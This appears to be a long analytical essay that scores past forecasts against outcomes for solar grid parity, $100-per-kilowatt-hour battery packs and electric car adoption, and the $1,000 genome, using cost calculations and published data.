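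Part of any forecast error may come from how installations are counted. For 2025, the IEA counts 634 gigawatts. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* reports 647 from the research group Ember, and TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports 664 from the industry association SolarPower Europe. *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from the IEA research programme IEA PVPS, gives about 690. One reason for the differences is that some statisticians count the direct current that panels can produce, while others count the smaller alternating current that reaches the grid. A forecast that misses one count by less than 10% may therefore match another.

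### Did growth follow the crossing?

If crossing a price threshold triggered rapid adoption, solar growth should have sped up afterwards. According to Naam, new solar plants began to compete with new fossil-fuel plants on raw cost in the mid-2010s. By October 2020, the IEA judged solar cheaper than new coal- or gas-fired plants in most countries.

| Period | World solar capacity (GW) | Average growth per year |
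|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 7 to 40 | 55% |
| 2010–2020 | 40 to about 770 | 34% |
| 2020–2025 | 770 to about 2,900 | 30% |
| 2026, expected | 2,900 to about 3,450 | 19% |

Growth was fastest when solar was most expensive, and it slowed as solar became competitive. Some slowing is normal, because a small market is easier to double than a large one. A possible exception is 2023, when annual installations grew by 93%, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). The jump followed a fall in panel prices, which roughly halved between November 2022 and late 2023. But it came years after solar reached parity, and growth fell back to about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

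Solar power's early growth came from subsidies, above all feed-in tariffs, which oblige grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price above the market price. Germany had about 36 gigawatts of solar capacity by early 2015, more than the United States, which had four times the population and much more sun. German households had reached retail parity only around 2012, so most of the country's boom happened before parity or while owners were still receiving guaranteed payments. Buyers in Japan had also depended heavily on subsidies. Growth there fell significantly when the subsidies expired in 2005, Lorenz and colleagues note.

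In the Netherlands, solar installations rose as the parity forecast predicted, but parity was not the only possible cause. Homes reached parity in 2011–2012, and installations more than tripled in 2012, to about 195 megawatts. Businesses and industry, whose electricity was cheaper, had no such surge. But the government also introduced a 15% grant for households in 2012, panel prices fell 44%, and households formed buying groups that negotiated discounts and handled the paperwork. Some 39,000 households applied for the grant, with systems averaging 2.92 kilowatts, or about 114 megawatts in all. That leaves about 64 megawatts of home solar installed without the grant, roughly what the whole country had installed the year before. Some grant recipients would have bought anyway, so parity may have contributed to the surge, but the data cannot separate its effect from the grant's.

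Growth in American home solar fell to 19% in 2016, the year that was supposed to bring parity nearly everywhere. It had been a record year in 2015, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2016 Year In Review*. Deutsche Bank had expected a rush before the tax credit expired, but Congress extended the credit in December 2015. *While you were getting worked up over oil prices* (2014) reports another forecast by the bank, that capacity in the ten states already at parity could grow as much as sixfold in three to four years. Those states produced 90% of American solar power, but national capacity grew only about two and a half times in the three years after 2014.

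Solar growth was also slow in other places that were forecast to reach parity early. Breyer forecast that Italy, Cyprus, the Caribbean and West Africa would be among the first. The Breakthrough Institute later saw signs of stalling in Italy and three other European countries. *Reigniting Europe's solar market* (Norman, 2026) describes a second European surge after 2022 that has since slowed too. Markets in Africa and Latin America are still so small in 2026 that de l'Epine (2026), who heads the IEA programme's market analysis, thinks the world cannot install a terawatt a year until they develop.

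China offers the most direct test. Lorenz and colleagues called parity there "a more elusive goal" because its coal power was so cheap, and they left rapid Chinese growth out of their base case. Yet China had about half of the world's solar capacity by the end of 2025. During 2025 the government stopped guaranteeing solar plants a fixed price and made new projects compete in auctions. According to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 gigawatts in 2026, down 37% from 383 in 2025. Some developers probably hurried to finish projects before the change, which would exaggerate the drop. Even so, such a large drop while panels remained cheap suggests that much of the growth depended on the guaranteed price.

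### Why the line moves down

Øvrebø reports that solar and wind producers in China now get much lower prices than before, an effect called value deflation. In most wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for every seller. Solar plants have almost no running costs, so when the sun shines they push the most expensive plants out of the market and the price falls. Solar plants in the same region produce at about the same time, so each new one lowers the price that all of them receive.

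*The Economics of Solar Electricity* (Baker, Fowlie and colleagues, 2013) explains that the first panels may earn more than average because sunny hours are often hours of high demand. It also explains that as solar grows, experience makes each panel cheaper, but coping with variable output raises costs in the rest of the power system.

Lion Hirth (2013) estimated in *The Market Value of Variable Renewables* that the price wind power earned in European markets fell from 110% of the average power price to 50–80% as its share of consumption rose from zero to 30%. Solar fell to similar levels at a share of only 15%, because its output is concentrated in fewer hours.

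Suppose the average power price is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price solar earns falls linearly from 6.6 cents when it is new to the market to 3.9 cents at a 15% share. Suppose also that a plant lasts 25 years and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity each year, with 6% interest and 1% maintenance. Developers will keep building until the price solar earns falls to their levelised cost.

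| Cost of the plant per watt | Levelised cost per kWh | Share of electricity at which new plants stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5.9 cents | 4% |
| $0.50 | 2.9 cents | 20% |
| $0.25 | 1.5 cents | 28% |

At $1 per watt, SunShot's target for large plants, solar power costs less than the average power price, yet solar stops growing at 4% of electricity. The last two rows are rough because they extend the line beyond the 15% in Hirth's estimate, but they show why Varun Sivaram and Shayle Kann argued in 2016, in *Solar Power Needs a More Ambitious Cost Target*, for complete systems at $0.25 per watt by 2050. Large American plants cost about $1 per watt in 2022, according to *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

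Learning may or may not cut solar's cost as fast as its value falls. If solar's share doubles from 5% to 10% in this example, its value falls by 16%. Cumulative production also roughly doubles, which at a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 20%, so solar becomes more profitable. If the share then doubles again to 20%, the value falls by 37% and the cost by only another 20%. Naam found learning rates of 30–40% for electricity from large solar plants, about twice the rates in most studies. At 40%, the cost would fall just enough to keep pace with the value. How far solar can grow without help therefore depends on which estimate of the learning rate is right.

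According to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026), installed solar capacity could supply more than 10% of electricity in 35 countries, up from 18 in 2023. In a growing number of markets, panel prices matter less than permits, grid connections, negative power prices and curtailment, in which grid operators order plants to switch off. Curtailment also raises the levelised cost, because a plant that loses 10% of its output has to earn 11% more on each unit it sells.

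### What batteries restore

Battery owners can buy electricity at midday and sell it in the evening, and their demand raises the price solar owners receive in sunny hours. In 2013, Baker and colleagues left storage out of their analysis of grid planning for the next few decades because it was too expensive. Batteries have become much cheaper since then.

Suppose a complete storage system costs $150 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, lasts 15 years, is financed at 6% interest, and is charged and discharged 330 times a year, losing 10% of the electricity it stores. Each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs 5.2 cents, plus the price of the electricity used to charge it. If midday power costs 2 cents, the total is 7.4 cents, including the electricity lost, and the battery makes money whenever the evening price is higher. At $300 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, the evening price would have to exceed 12.6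 cents.

Batteries do little to even out solar supply between summer and winter. Naam points out that German solar plants produce a fifth as much in December as in June, although demand is higher in winter. A battery that stored summer power for winter would run once a year, and under the same assumptions each kilowatt-hour would cost more than $17. Also, as more batteries supply power in the evening, the evening price falls and each new battery earns less.

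Breyer expected solar with storage to reach retail parity about four years after solar with net metering. Batteries have not prevented the 2026 decline in installations, but the IEA and BloombergNEF both expect installations to grow again from 2027, more slowly than in recent years. Storage may raise the share of electricity that solar can supply before it becomes unprofitable, but the record is still too short to show by how much.

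### Scoring the four claims

Forecasts that solar would become competitive once it reached wholesale parity were too early, because solar with a large market share needs a price well below the average power price. Forecasts of retail parity are often too vague to score, because retail parity depends on tax credits and billing rules that headlines left out.

Predicted dates for solar to reach cost targets or grid parity have a mixed record. Large plants met SunShot's cost target three years early and reached costs that the IEA had projected for decades later, but American home solar missed both the Solar America Initiative's target and Deutsche Bank's forecast date.

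Most forecasts of world solar capacity were too low, often by a factor of two or more. The claim that parity itself would speed up adoption was wrong, since worldwide growth was faster before parity than after it.

Numerical forecasts of solar's impact have been more accurate than expected. Lorenz and colleagues thought 200–400 gigawatts would supply 1.5–3% of the world's electricity in 2020. Naam put the share at just over 2% at the end of 2019, inside their range, but reaching it took 633 gigawatts, so they had overestimated what each gigawatt would contribute. Shah and Booream-Phelps expected solar to supply nearly 10% of the world's electricity within 20 years, by about 2035. The capacity in place at the end of 2025 could supply about 10.5% of demand if no plant had to curtail its output. Actual output is lower, but solar will probably reach their figure several years early.

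## Battery packs at $100 per kilowatt-hour

Solar forecasters disagreed about which electricity price counted as parity, but electric car forecasters mostly agreed on a battery pack price of $100 per kilowatt-hour. They expected electric cars to cost no more than petrol cars at that price, and sales to take off. The average pack fell to that price, adjusted for inflation, in about the year BloombergNEF had predicted. But electric cars still cost more than petrol cars in Europe and North America, and in China demand took off about two years before packs became that cheap.

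### Where the number came from

The $100 goal dates from the early 1990s, when American carmakers and the federal government set up the United States Advanced Battery Consortium. Its long-term goal was a battery that cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour. The National Research Council's *Effectiveness of the United States Advanced Battery Consortium as a Government-Industry Partnership* (1998) gives the 1994 calculation behind the goal. A car with a range of 150 miles would carry a $3,750 battery, which implies a capacity of 37.5 kilowatt-hours. If the battery lasted ten years and the owner drove 15,000 miles a year, it would cost 2.5 cents a mile. Electricity would add about 1 cent, for a total of about 3.5 cents a mile, compared with about 4 cents for the fuel in a petrol car.

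This was parity in lifetime cost. The buyer would still have paid $3,750 more at the dealership, because the consortium assumed that a motor and its electronics would cost the same as an engine and gearbox. The council's reviewers saw no data to support that assumption. Parity also depended on how long the battery lasted, since one that wore out after five years would have cost 5 cents a mile by itself. In 2026 dollars, $100 from 1994 is more than $200.

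The U.S. Department of Energy later tied the threshold to the car's range. *EV Everywhere Grand Challenge Battery Status and Cost Reduction Prospects* (Howell, 2012) set a target of $300 per usable kilowatt-hour for a car that could go 100 miles and $110 for one that could go 300. The department's targets kept falling over the following decade. It set one of $125 by 2022, and by the end of 2020 it was aiming for $80 by 2030, according to Utility Dive. Green Car Reports describes a later interview in which Howell called about $60 a viable target. At that price, he said, an electric car would cost 26 cents a mile over its life, compared with 27 cents for a petrol car.

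Meanwhile, the engineering goal had become a prediction about buyers. Bloomberg (2017) quoted James Frith, a BloombergNEF analyst, as saying that many people saw $100 as "a tipping point in the adoption of EVs".

### What the saving on an engine can pay for

The threshold for sticker parity comes from a short calculation. An electric car does without an engine, gearbox and exhaust, but it needs a motor, power electronics, a charger and high-voltage cables. Whatever money is left over can pay for the battery:

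threshold price = (cost of petrol powertrain − cost of electric parts other than the battery) / pack size

In 2017 the bank UBS took apart a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour pack, and estimated what each part cost. *Update on electric vehicle costs in the United States through 2030* (Lutsey and Nicholas, 2019) reproduces the figures. A comparable petrol powertrain cost $6,800. The Bolt's electric parts other than the battery cost about $3,450, and UBS expected them to cost about $3,030 by 2025, which would leave $3,770 for the battery. It also expected an electric car to be $800 cheaper to assemble by then, and to carry $800 less in overheads such as research and administration. Those savings would leave $5,370 for the battery.

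| Pack size | Range of an average American car | Threshold price, counting only the powertrain | Threshold price, counting assembly and overheads too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kWh | about 140 miles | $94 | $134 |
| 60 kWh | about 205 miles | $63 | $90 |
| 75 kWh | about 250 miles | $50 | $72 |
| 90 kWh | about 300 miles | $42 | $60 |

When the pack grows from 60 to 90 kilowatt-hours, the threshold falls by a third, from $90 to $60 per kilowatt-hour, because the same saving has to pay for a battery 50% larger. A threshold of $100 fits a pack of about 54 kilowatt-hours if all the savings count, or about 38 if the carmaker saves nothing on assembly and overheads. These thresholds are in 2017 dollars. With inflation at 2.5% a year, they would be about 25% higher in 2026 dollars, so $90 becomes $112 and $60 becomes $75.

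The overheads are the weakest part of the calculation. UBS put them at about $10,600 for each Bolt in 2017, against $4,000 for the petrol car, presumably because General Motors was spreading its research costs over few sales. On those numbers, the Bolt would have cost about $3,100 more to make than the petrol car even with a free battery. The threshold therefore depends on electric cars already selling in large numbers, which is what reaching the threshold should bring about.

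Larger vehicles also need packs well below $100 per kilowatt-hour to reach parity. Lutsey and Nicholas assumed that the petrol powertrain costs 18% more than the one UBS priced for an average American car, and 74% more for a sport utility vehicle. They also assumed that the sport utility vehicle's electric parts cost 47% more. Counting only the powertrain, the saving is then about $5,000 for the car and $7,400 for the sport utility vehicle. But a range of 250 miles takes 75 kilowatt-hours in the car and 128 in the larger vehicle, so parity requires pack prices of $67 and $58 per kilowatt-hour. The car's threshold is above the $50 in the table because its engine is more expensive than the one UBS priced.

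The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, independently reached similar numbers. Haresh Kamath, who manages its energy storage programme, told Utility Dive in December 2020 that cars with 40-kilowatt-hour packs already matched petrol cars on purchase price. The institute estimated that packs then cost at least $120 per kilowatt-hour, and that cars with 60-kilowatt-hour packs would match petrol cars at $80. Both 40 × $120 and 60 × $80 come to $4,800 per pack, which is between the $3,770 and $5,370 calculated from the UBS figures.

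A forecaster who accounts for pack size therefore gives several dates. *Light-Duty Electric Vehicle Costs and Consumer Benefits in the United States* (2022), from the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), put price parity in 2024–2026 for cars with ranges of 150 to 200 miles. It expected parity in 2026–2029 for 250 to 300 miles and in 2029–2032 for 350 to 400.

### BloombergNEF's dates

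BloombergNEF, which has tracked pack prices since 2010, forecast both the year in which the average pack would cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour and the year in which electric cars would cost no more than petrol cars. CleanTechnica's *BNEF Shocker* (2019) lists three successive dates for car price parity.

| Year of forecast | Average pack price that year | Average pack below $100 | Electric cars at price parity |
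|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $209 | By 2025 | 2026 |
| 2018 | $176 | | 2024 |
| 2019 | $156 | Close to it by 2023, below it in 2024 | 2022 |
| 2020 | $137 | $101 by 2023 | |
| 2021 | $132 | By 2024, or two years later if materials stayed expensive | |
| 2022 | $151 | By 2026 | |
| 2023 | $139 | After 2025 ($113 in 2025, $80 in 2030) | |

The forecast date for car parity moved four years closer in two years, as batteries became cheaper. The last date applied first to large cars in the European Union, and in 2022 BloombergNEF judged that premium electric cars were arguably at parity. The date was much too early for most other cars. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices See Largest Drop Since 2017* (2024) reported parity in China but not in many other markets, and a year later electric cars still cost more in Europe and North America. Each revision made the forecast less accurate for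 those two regions.

UBS made a similar mistake in its 2020 study of battery cells, *Battery is still key to success of EVs*. It expected most manufacturers to reach $100 in 2021–2022, leaving a cost gap with petrol cars of $1,900 in 2022 that would close by 2024. Even on that forecast, a $100 pack was not quite enough for electric cars to match petrol cars on sticker price. In *Low-Cost Batteries Have Made Some EVs as Cheap as Gas Cars*, LeVine (2024) reported BloombergNEF's view that prices had crossed the threshold but would have to fall further before most electric cars could compete.

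### Whether the price ever crossed

The answer depends on which packs are counted and which year's dollars are used. The figures in the middle columns of this table come from compounding the yearly inflation-adjusted price changes that BloombergNEF reports, so they may be off by a dollar or two.

| Year | All packs, as published | All packs, 2026 dollars | All packs, 2020 dollars | Electric-car packs, as published |
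|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $137 | $174 | $137 | $126 |
| 2021 | $132 | $164 | $129 | $118 |
| 2022 | $151 | $175 | $138 | $138 |
| 2023 | $139 | $151 | $118 | $128 |
| 2024 | $115 | $121 | $95 | $97 |
| 2025 | $108 | $111 | $87 | $99 |
| 2026 | $117 | $117 | $92 | $104 |

The published price of electric-car packs was below $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 2025 but above it in 2026. In 2026 dollars it has never been below $100, because the 2024 price becomes $102 or $103 and the 2025 price is about the same. The forecasts were for the average price of all packs, which has not been below $100 in any year's published figures.

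However, a forecast made in 2020 should be judged in 2020 dollars, not 2026 dollars. BloombergNEF stated the near-term forecasts in its 2022 and 2023 surveys in survey-year dollars, and its earlier forecasts were probably in constant dollars too. Measured this way, the record is good. In 2020 dollars, the average pack price fell to $95 in 2024 and was still below $100 in 2026. That matched the 2019 and 2021 forecasts, and was a year later than the 2020 forecast and about a year earlier than the 2017 one. In 2022 dollars, the average reached $96 in 2025, a year earlier than forecast, but was back at about $101 in 2026.

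Adjusting the threshold for inflation is reasonable because petrol cars also became more expensive. BloombergNEF noted in 2022 that the average new vehicle in the United States sold for more than $48,000, a record, and that combustion cars were costing more to make. Most headlines, however, presented the forecasts as promising a price of $100 per kilowatt-hour without adjusting for inflation, and packs have not yet reached that price.

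The price of battery packs fell by about 20% a year in real terms between 2010 and 2020, then by only about 6% a year between 2020 and 2026, with increases in 2022 and 2026. Extending the earlier trend from 2020 would have produced a forecast of $100 by the middle of 2022. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-ion Battery Pack Prices Rise for First Time* (2022) attributed the 2022 increase to expensive raw materials and components and to general inflation.

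BloombergNEF's forecasts for the following year have missed by about 10% on average, after adjusting for inflation. Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF* (2021) reported a forecast of $135 for 2022, and EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported one of $105 for 2026. Both were too low, while the forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were too high. When the price is falling by 6% a year, a 10% error moves the crossing date by about a year and a half.

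The experience curve did not explain the timing well. BloombergNEF's *Battery Pack Prices Fall As Market Ramps Up* (2019) predicted that the price would drop below $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, as cumulative demand passed 2 terawatt-hours. Annual demand was about 600 gigawatt-hours in 2022, nearly double the year before, and BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023) put it at 950 in 2023. So cumulative demand must have passed 2 terawatt-hours in 2023, a year earlier than predicted, when the average pack price was still $118 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 dollars.

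The price then fell by a fifth in 2024, partly because factories could make more than 2.5 times as many batteries as customers wanted. BloombergNEF also listed slower growth in electric-car sales among the causes. That slowdown therefore helped bring about the crossing, which believers in the tipping point would have read as a sign that sales were about to surge. In 2026, by contrast, demand pushed prices up. Joule Post reports that demand for grid storage, mainly in China, tightened the supply of cheap lithium iron phosphate cells and raised prices, while the price of electric-car packs rose only 2%.

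### Three regions at different prices

If the pack price determined adoption, the regions with the cheapest packs would have the highest electric share of car sales. The pack prices below are averages for all packs, including those for buses and grid storage, in the dollars each survey used. The bottom row covers only the United States for 2022 to 2024.

| Region | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
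|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $127 | $126 | $94 | $84 | $88 |
| Europe | $169 | $151 | $139 | $131 | $130 |
| North America | $157 | $140 | $123 | $121 | $145 |

China fits the prediction. *EVs Are Already Cheaper in China* (Fazal, 2026) reports that 70% of the battery-electric cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than their conventional equivalents. By industry counts, battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids together made up just over half of Chinese car sales that year.

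Pack prices do not explain the difference in electric car adoption between Europe and the United States. The plug-in share was a little under 30% in Europe and about 10% in the United States, although packs were more expensive in Europe in every year from 2022 to 2025. Electric cars cost more than petrol cars in both places. The International Energy Agency put the gap in 2024 at about 20% in Germany and 30% in the United States, so car prices may explain part of the difference in adoption.

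Regulation explains more of the trend in Europe's electric car sales. According to *Wayward EV Sales Forecasts* (McKerracher, 2025), sales there jumped in 2020 and 2021 as the European Union tightened its limits on carbon dioxide from new cars. Growth slowed from 2022 to 2024, even though battery packs became about 18% cheaper, and picked up again when the limits tightened in 2025. Carmakers have a reason to sell more electric cars in the years when the limits tighten, whatever batteries cost.

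The timing in China also fits the $100 threshold poorly. BloombergNEF's early outlooks forecast that Chinese demand would depend on government policy until 2025, but McKerracher dates the shift to ordinary consumer demand to around 2022, when packs in China cost $127. This is less surprising because the threshold was too strict for small cars. A 40-kilowatt-hour car can match a petrol car with packs at up to $134, and Chinese buyers could choose electric city cars that started at $5,000.

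The $100 threshold was too lenient for American cars. At 2026 average prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack costs about $3,400 more in North America than in China. That difference is nearly three-quarters of the roughly $4,700, in 2026 dollars, that a carmaker saves by leaving out the engine and gearbox. The price gap between the two regions widened from 24% in 2022 to 65% in 2026.

The United States also ended its federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars on 30 September 2025. On a 75-kilowatt-hour pack, the full credit was worth $100 per kilowatt-hour, enough to pay for the whole pack at the threshold price. Battery-electric cars fell from about 10% of American sales in the last quarter with the credit to about 6% in the next. Buyers had hurried to beat the deadline, so the drop overstates the lasting effect. But carmakers and battery makers did not treat the drop as temporary. Kothari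 reports that General Motors, Tesla, LG Energy Solution and SK On have cut their American output of car batteries and turned to grid storage.

### Sales forecasts that missed in both directions

Forecasts ranged from almost no electric cars to almost all cars being electric. The 2025 outcomes in the table are BloombergNEF's mid-2025 estimates and include plug-in hybrids.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Mark |
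|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, 2015 | 46 million plug-in cars on the road in 2040 | 78 million by the end of 2025 | Early by about 15 years |
| UBS, 2017 | 14.2 million sold in 2025 | About 22 million | Early |
| UBS, 2020 | About 17% of car sales in 2025 | About 25% | Early |
| Ark Invest, 2015 | 17 million battery-electric cars sold in 2022 | Under 8 million | Late |
| CleanTechnica | 34–46 million sold in 2025 | About 22 million | Late |
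| Tony Seba | All new vehicles electric by 2025 | About 25% | Late |

OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, expected 4.7 million fully electric cars on the road by 2040, but the world had that many at the beginning of 2020. Ark Invest, an American fund manager that invests in new technologies, missed by more than a factor of two and then made a higher forecast. In 2022 it predicted 40 million battery-electric sales in 2026, nearly double the 2025 total for all plug-in cars. Seba, a writer with the think tank RethinkX, was wrong by a factor of four.

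The 2017 UBS forecast may have been more accurate than it appears. RenewEconomy inferred that UBS was counting only fully electric cars, which make up roughly two-thirds of plug-in sales. If so, its forecast of 14.2 million was about right. The 2020 forecast is more informative because UBS was too optimistic about costs but too pessimistic about sales. The cost gap in Europe and North America had not closed by 2024, the date UBS had forecast, yet worldwide sales of electric cars were far higher than UBS expected. BloombergNEF had also expected sales to stay low until cost parity unless subsidies closed the gap. Governments did much more to close it than either firm had assumed.

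McKerracher, who runs BloombergNEF's transport research, blames the optimists' errors on extrapolation. Many of their forecasts date from the pandemic, when subsidies, new models, low interest rates and spare income all raised sales. Growth rates usually fall as a market matures, so he advises asking how much longer an exponential trend can last before working out what would follow if it continued. When forecasts differ widely, he says, it is often safe to ignore the extremes, which are "usually self-serving in some way". BloombergNEF sells forecasts of its own, and his article does not mention its dates for car price parity. But his point about extremes fits the table, in which an oil producers' group gave the lowest forecast and electric car enthusiasts gave the highest.

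He is more candid about his firm's sales forecasts, which BloombergNEF raised for years and then cut, mainly because of policy changes in the United States. Battery prices fell faster than the firm had expected, but Americans outside California bought fewer electric cars than it had forecast because it had underestimated how much range and power they would want. A range of 300 miles is becoming the standard, which requires a pack of about 90 kilowatt-hours in an average car and puts the parity threshold closer to $60 per kilowatt-hour than $100, in 2017 dollars. Full-size electric pickup trucks need much larger packs, which delays both parity and the date when carmakers can sell them at a profit.

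In *How is the electric vehicle world shifting?*, UBS now uses a broader test, describing electric cars as approaching "triple parity" with petrol cars in cost, range and charging time. One of the five newer cells it took apart costs $55 per kilowatt-hour, almost half the cost of the cells it examined in 2020. Chinese cells are about 35% cheaper than their rivals, a difference of around $2,000 per car. UBS thinks Chinese firms building factories abroad to avoid trade barriers could face costs 20–25% higher, which would delay the savings in places like Europe by three to four years.

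## The $1,000 genome

Genome sequencing fell in price far faster than solar panels or batteries, and forecasters predicted the decline fairly well. They were worse at predicting who would use it. The head of the leading sequencing company expected hospitals to routinely sequence every newborn by 2019. At the end of 2025, American researchers were still launching their first multistate trial of newborn sequencing.

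### A target set in 2004

The idea is slightly older than the December 2001 retreat to which Jacob traced it. The *Nature* paper on the first draft of the human genome had mentioned it earlier that year, as Jeffery Schloss, who ran the institute's technology programme, pointed out in Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*.

In February 2004 the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent body, invited researchers to apply for funding to develop technology that could sequence a genome for about $1,000. The call, *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004), estimated that reaching this goal could take "as much as ten years". A parallel call aimed for $100,000 in about five years.

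The agency chose $1,000 because, it said, genomes at that cost "would revolutionize biological research and medicine". It named no existing test that a $1,000 genome would undercut, so the threshold claim is too vague to score, though the price and dates are clear enough.

NIH also funded research to help make its own forecast come true. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss describes how the programme deliberately spread its risk, with projects ranging from miniaturising existing methods to reading DNA as it passes through a nanopore, a hole barely wider than the molecule. Of the 67 investigators who won grants between 2004 and 2013, 35 had never had NIH funding. Schloss credits the programme with contributing to versions of nearly all the newer sequencing machines now on sale.

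### When the cost crossed the line

Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain how the institute estimates the cost of a genome. The sequencing centres it funds report what they spend per megabase, or million letters of DNA, and the institute scales this up:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The human genome is about 3,000 megabases long, and coverage is the average number of times the machines read each letter. The institute raised coverage from 6 to 30 in 2008 because its centres switched to machines that read short fragments of DNA, which are harder to place correctly. In May 2022, the last month in the series, a megabase cost about $0.006, so a genome cost about $540.

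| Date | Estimated cost per genome | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | $18.5 million | NHGRI awards its first grants |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | Last figure for the older machines |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | Five-year target of $100,000 falls due |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | The rapid fall ends |
| January 2014 | $4,008 | Illumina announces the $1,000 genome |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | Centres are using Illumina's new machines |
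| February 2019 | $989 | First figure below $1,000 |
| May 2022 | About $540 | Latest figure |

From 2016 onwards, these dates follow the chapter's figures per megabase, because its table of costs per genome runs three reporting periods behind them.

The $100,000 forecast was on time. The estimated cost of a genome was $108,065 in July 2009 and fell below the target by October, five years after the first grants. Extending the 2008–2011 trend would have put the $1,000 genome in early 2013. Instead, the cost fell by less than half between October 2011 and April 2015, then dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter.

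By the institute's own accounts, the $1,000 genome arrived in February 2019, five years late. Adjusting for inflation changes the date, because the cost stayed near $1,000 for more than three years. The October 2015 figure is about $990 in 2004 dollars, so in real terms the cost first reached $1,000 then, although it rose back above that level several times before 2019.

The delay was longer under the strictest reading of the goal, because NIH ultimately wanted a sequence that researchers could assemble from scratch. Most laboratories instead match short fragments to the reference genome that the Human Genome Project produced at great expense. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore call the result "the $1000 alignment" and note that the longer reads that make assembly easier cost more than $1,000 in 2020.

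The estimates are also partly hypothetical, because until 2009 the centres mostly sequenced other things and the institute inferred the cost of a human genome from that work. Its estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is about the same size and was published that year, cost roughly $30 million over the life of the project.

### What the $1,000 paid for

In January 2014 Jay Flatley, the chief executive of Illumina, announced a machine that could sequence human genomes for less than $1,000 each. According to MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?*, that price covered machines, chemicals and sample preparation. Illumina also counted labour.

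The $1,000 cost depended on the laboratory being very busy, however. Illumina sold the machines in sets of at least ten, starting at $10 million a set. Each machine could sequence 16 genomes in a three-day run, so a set running all year could sequence about 19,500. Over three years, the period over which NHGRI writes off equipment, the machines would add about $170 to the cost of each genome. A laboratory with 3,000 samples a year would pay about $1,100 per genome for the machines alone.

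Genetic Literacy Project's *What will the $1000 genome buy?* (2013) had already asked whether $1,000 was a cost or a price, and whether it included interpreting the genome and storing the data. Later round-number prices cover even less. At a 2022 workshop described in the National Academies' *The Future of Genomics in Precision Health Care* (2023), the geneticist David Ledbetter said that Illumina's $200 genome was essentially the list price of the chemicals. Euan Ashley of Stanford University said there that several companies had announced genomes for around $100. But laboratories were billing $3,000 to $12,000 for most clinical genomes, according to the National Academies' *Improving Health Through Genomics* (2023).

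*Is Illumina's $1000 Genome a Realty* (Dark Daily, April 2014) put the price of analysing an exome, the 1% or so of the genome that codes for proteins, at $3,000 to $13,000. Patients' bills therefore hardly changed in eight years, while NHGRI's estimate of the sequencing cost fell by almost 90%. Patients did get more for their money, since a genome contains far more information than an exome. But at $540, sequencing makes up only 4.5% to 18% of a clinical bill, so making it free would cut the bill by less than a fifth.

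A clinical laboratory must also meet higher standards than a research centre. Cancer specialists may compare a tumour with the patient's healthy tissue at a coverage above 90x, which requires at least $1,600 of sequencing at 2022 costs.

### Forecasts of how many people would use it

In 2009, Flatley told *The Times* that a complete DNA read-out for every newborn would be feasible and affordable in less than five years and routine by 2019, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. A genome cost about $100,000 at the time, according to the Progress Educational Trust, and he thought the remaining limits were "sociological", such as worries about misinformation and ethics.

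Illumina's president, Francis de Souza, was more cautious. MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014) reports his estimate of 228,000 human genomes sequenced by the end of that year and 1.6 million by 2017. To estimate how much storage genomic data would need, Stephens and colleagues projected in 2015 that between 100 million and 2 billion people would have their genomes sequenced by 2025.

| Forecast | Outcome | Mark |
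|---|---|---|
| Flatley, 2009: sequencing at birth affordable within five years | Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in January 2014 | On time |
| Flatley, 2009: every newborn sequenced by 2019 | Pilot studies only, as of late 2025 | Late |
| De Souza, 2014: 1.6 million genomes by 2017 | More than 1.5 million by 2018 | On time |
| Stephens and colleagues, 2015: 100 million to 2 billion people by 2025 | In 2018, large research programmes were aiming for about 25 million in all | Probably late |
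| NHGRI, 2004: $1,000 genomes as part of medical care | Common for some rare diseases and cancers, not for most patients | Too vague to score |

De Souza's forecast deserves some caution because both his numbers and the outcome come from Illumina's own estimates. The company later put the 2015 total at the equivalent of only a little over 50,000 genomes, each read 30 times. If that count is right, the total grew about thirtyfold in three years, just after the cost at NHGRI's centres fell by two-thirds.

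The adoption claim predicts this kind of surge, and neither solar power nor electric cars had a similar one after parity. But the buyers were mostly governments and research funders. De Souza said more than 80% of the genomes up to 2014 belonged to research projects. The British government launched its 100,000-genome sequencing plan in 2013, before Illumina announced its machine.

The projection by Stephens and colleagues required much more. To get from 1.5 million genomes in 2018 to 100 million in 2025, the low end of their range, the total would have had to grow by 82% a year. Even if every research programme had met its target by then, other sequencing would have had to supply three-quarters of the 100 million.

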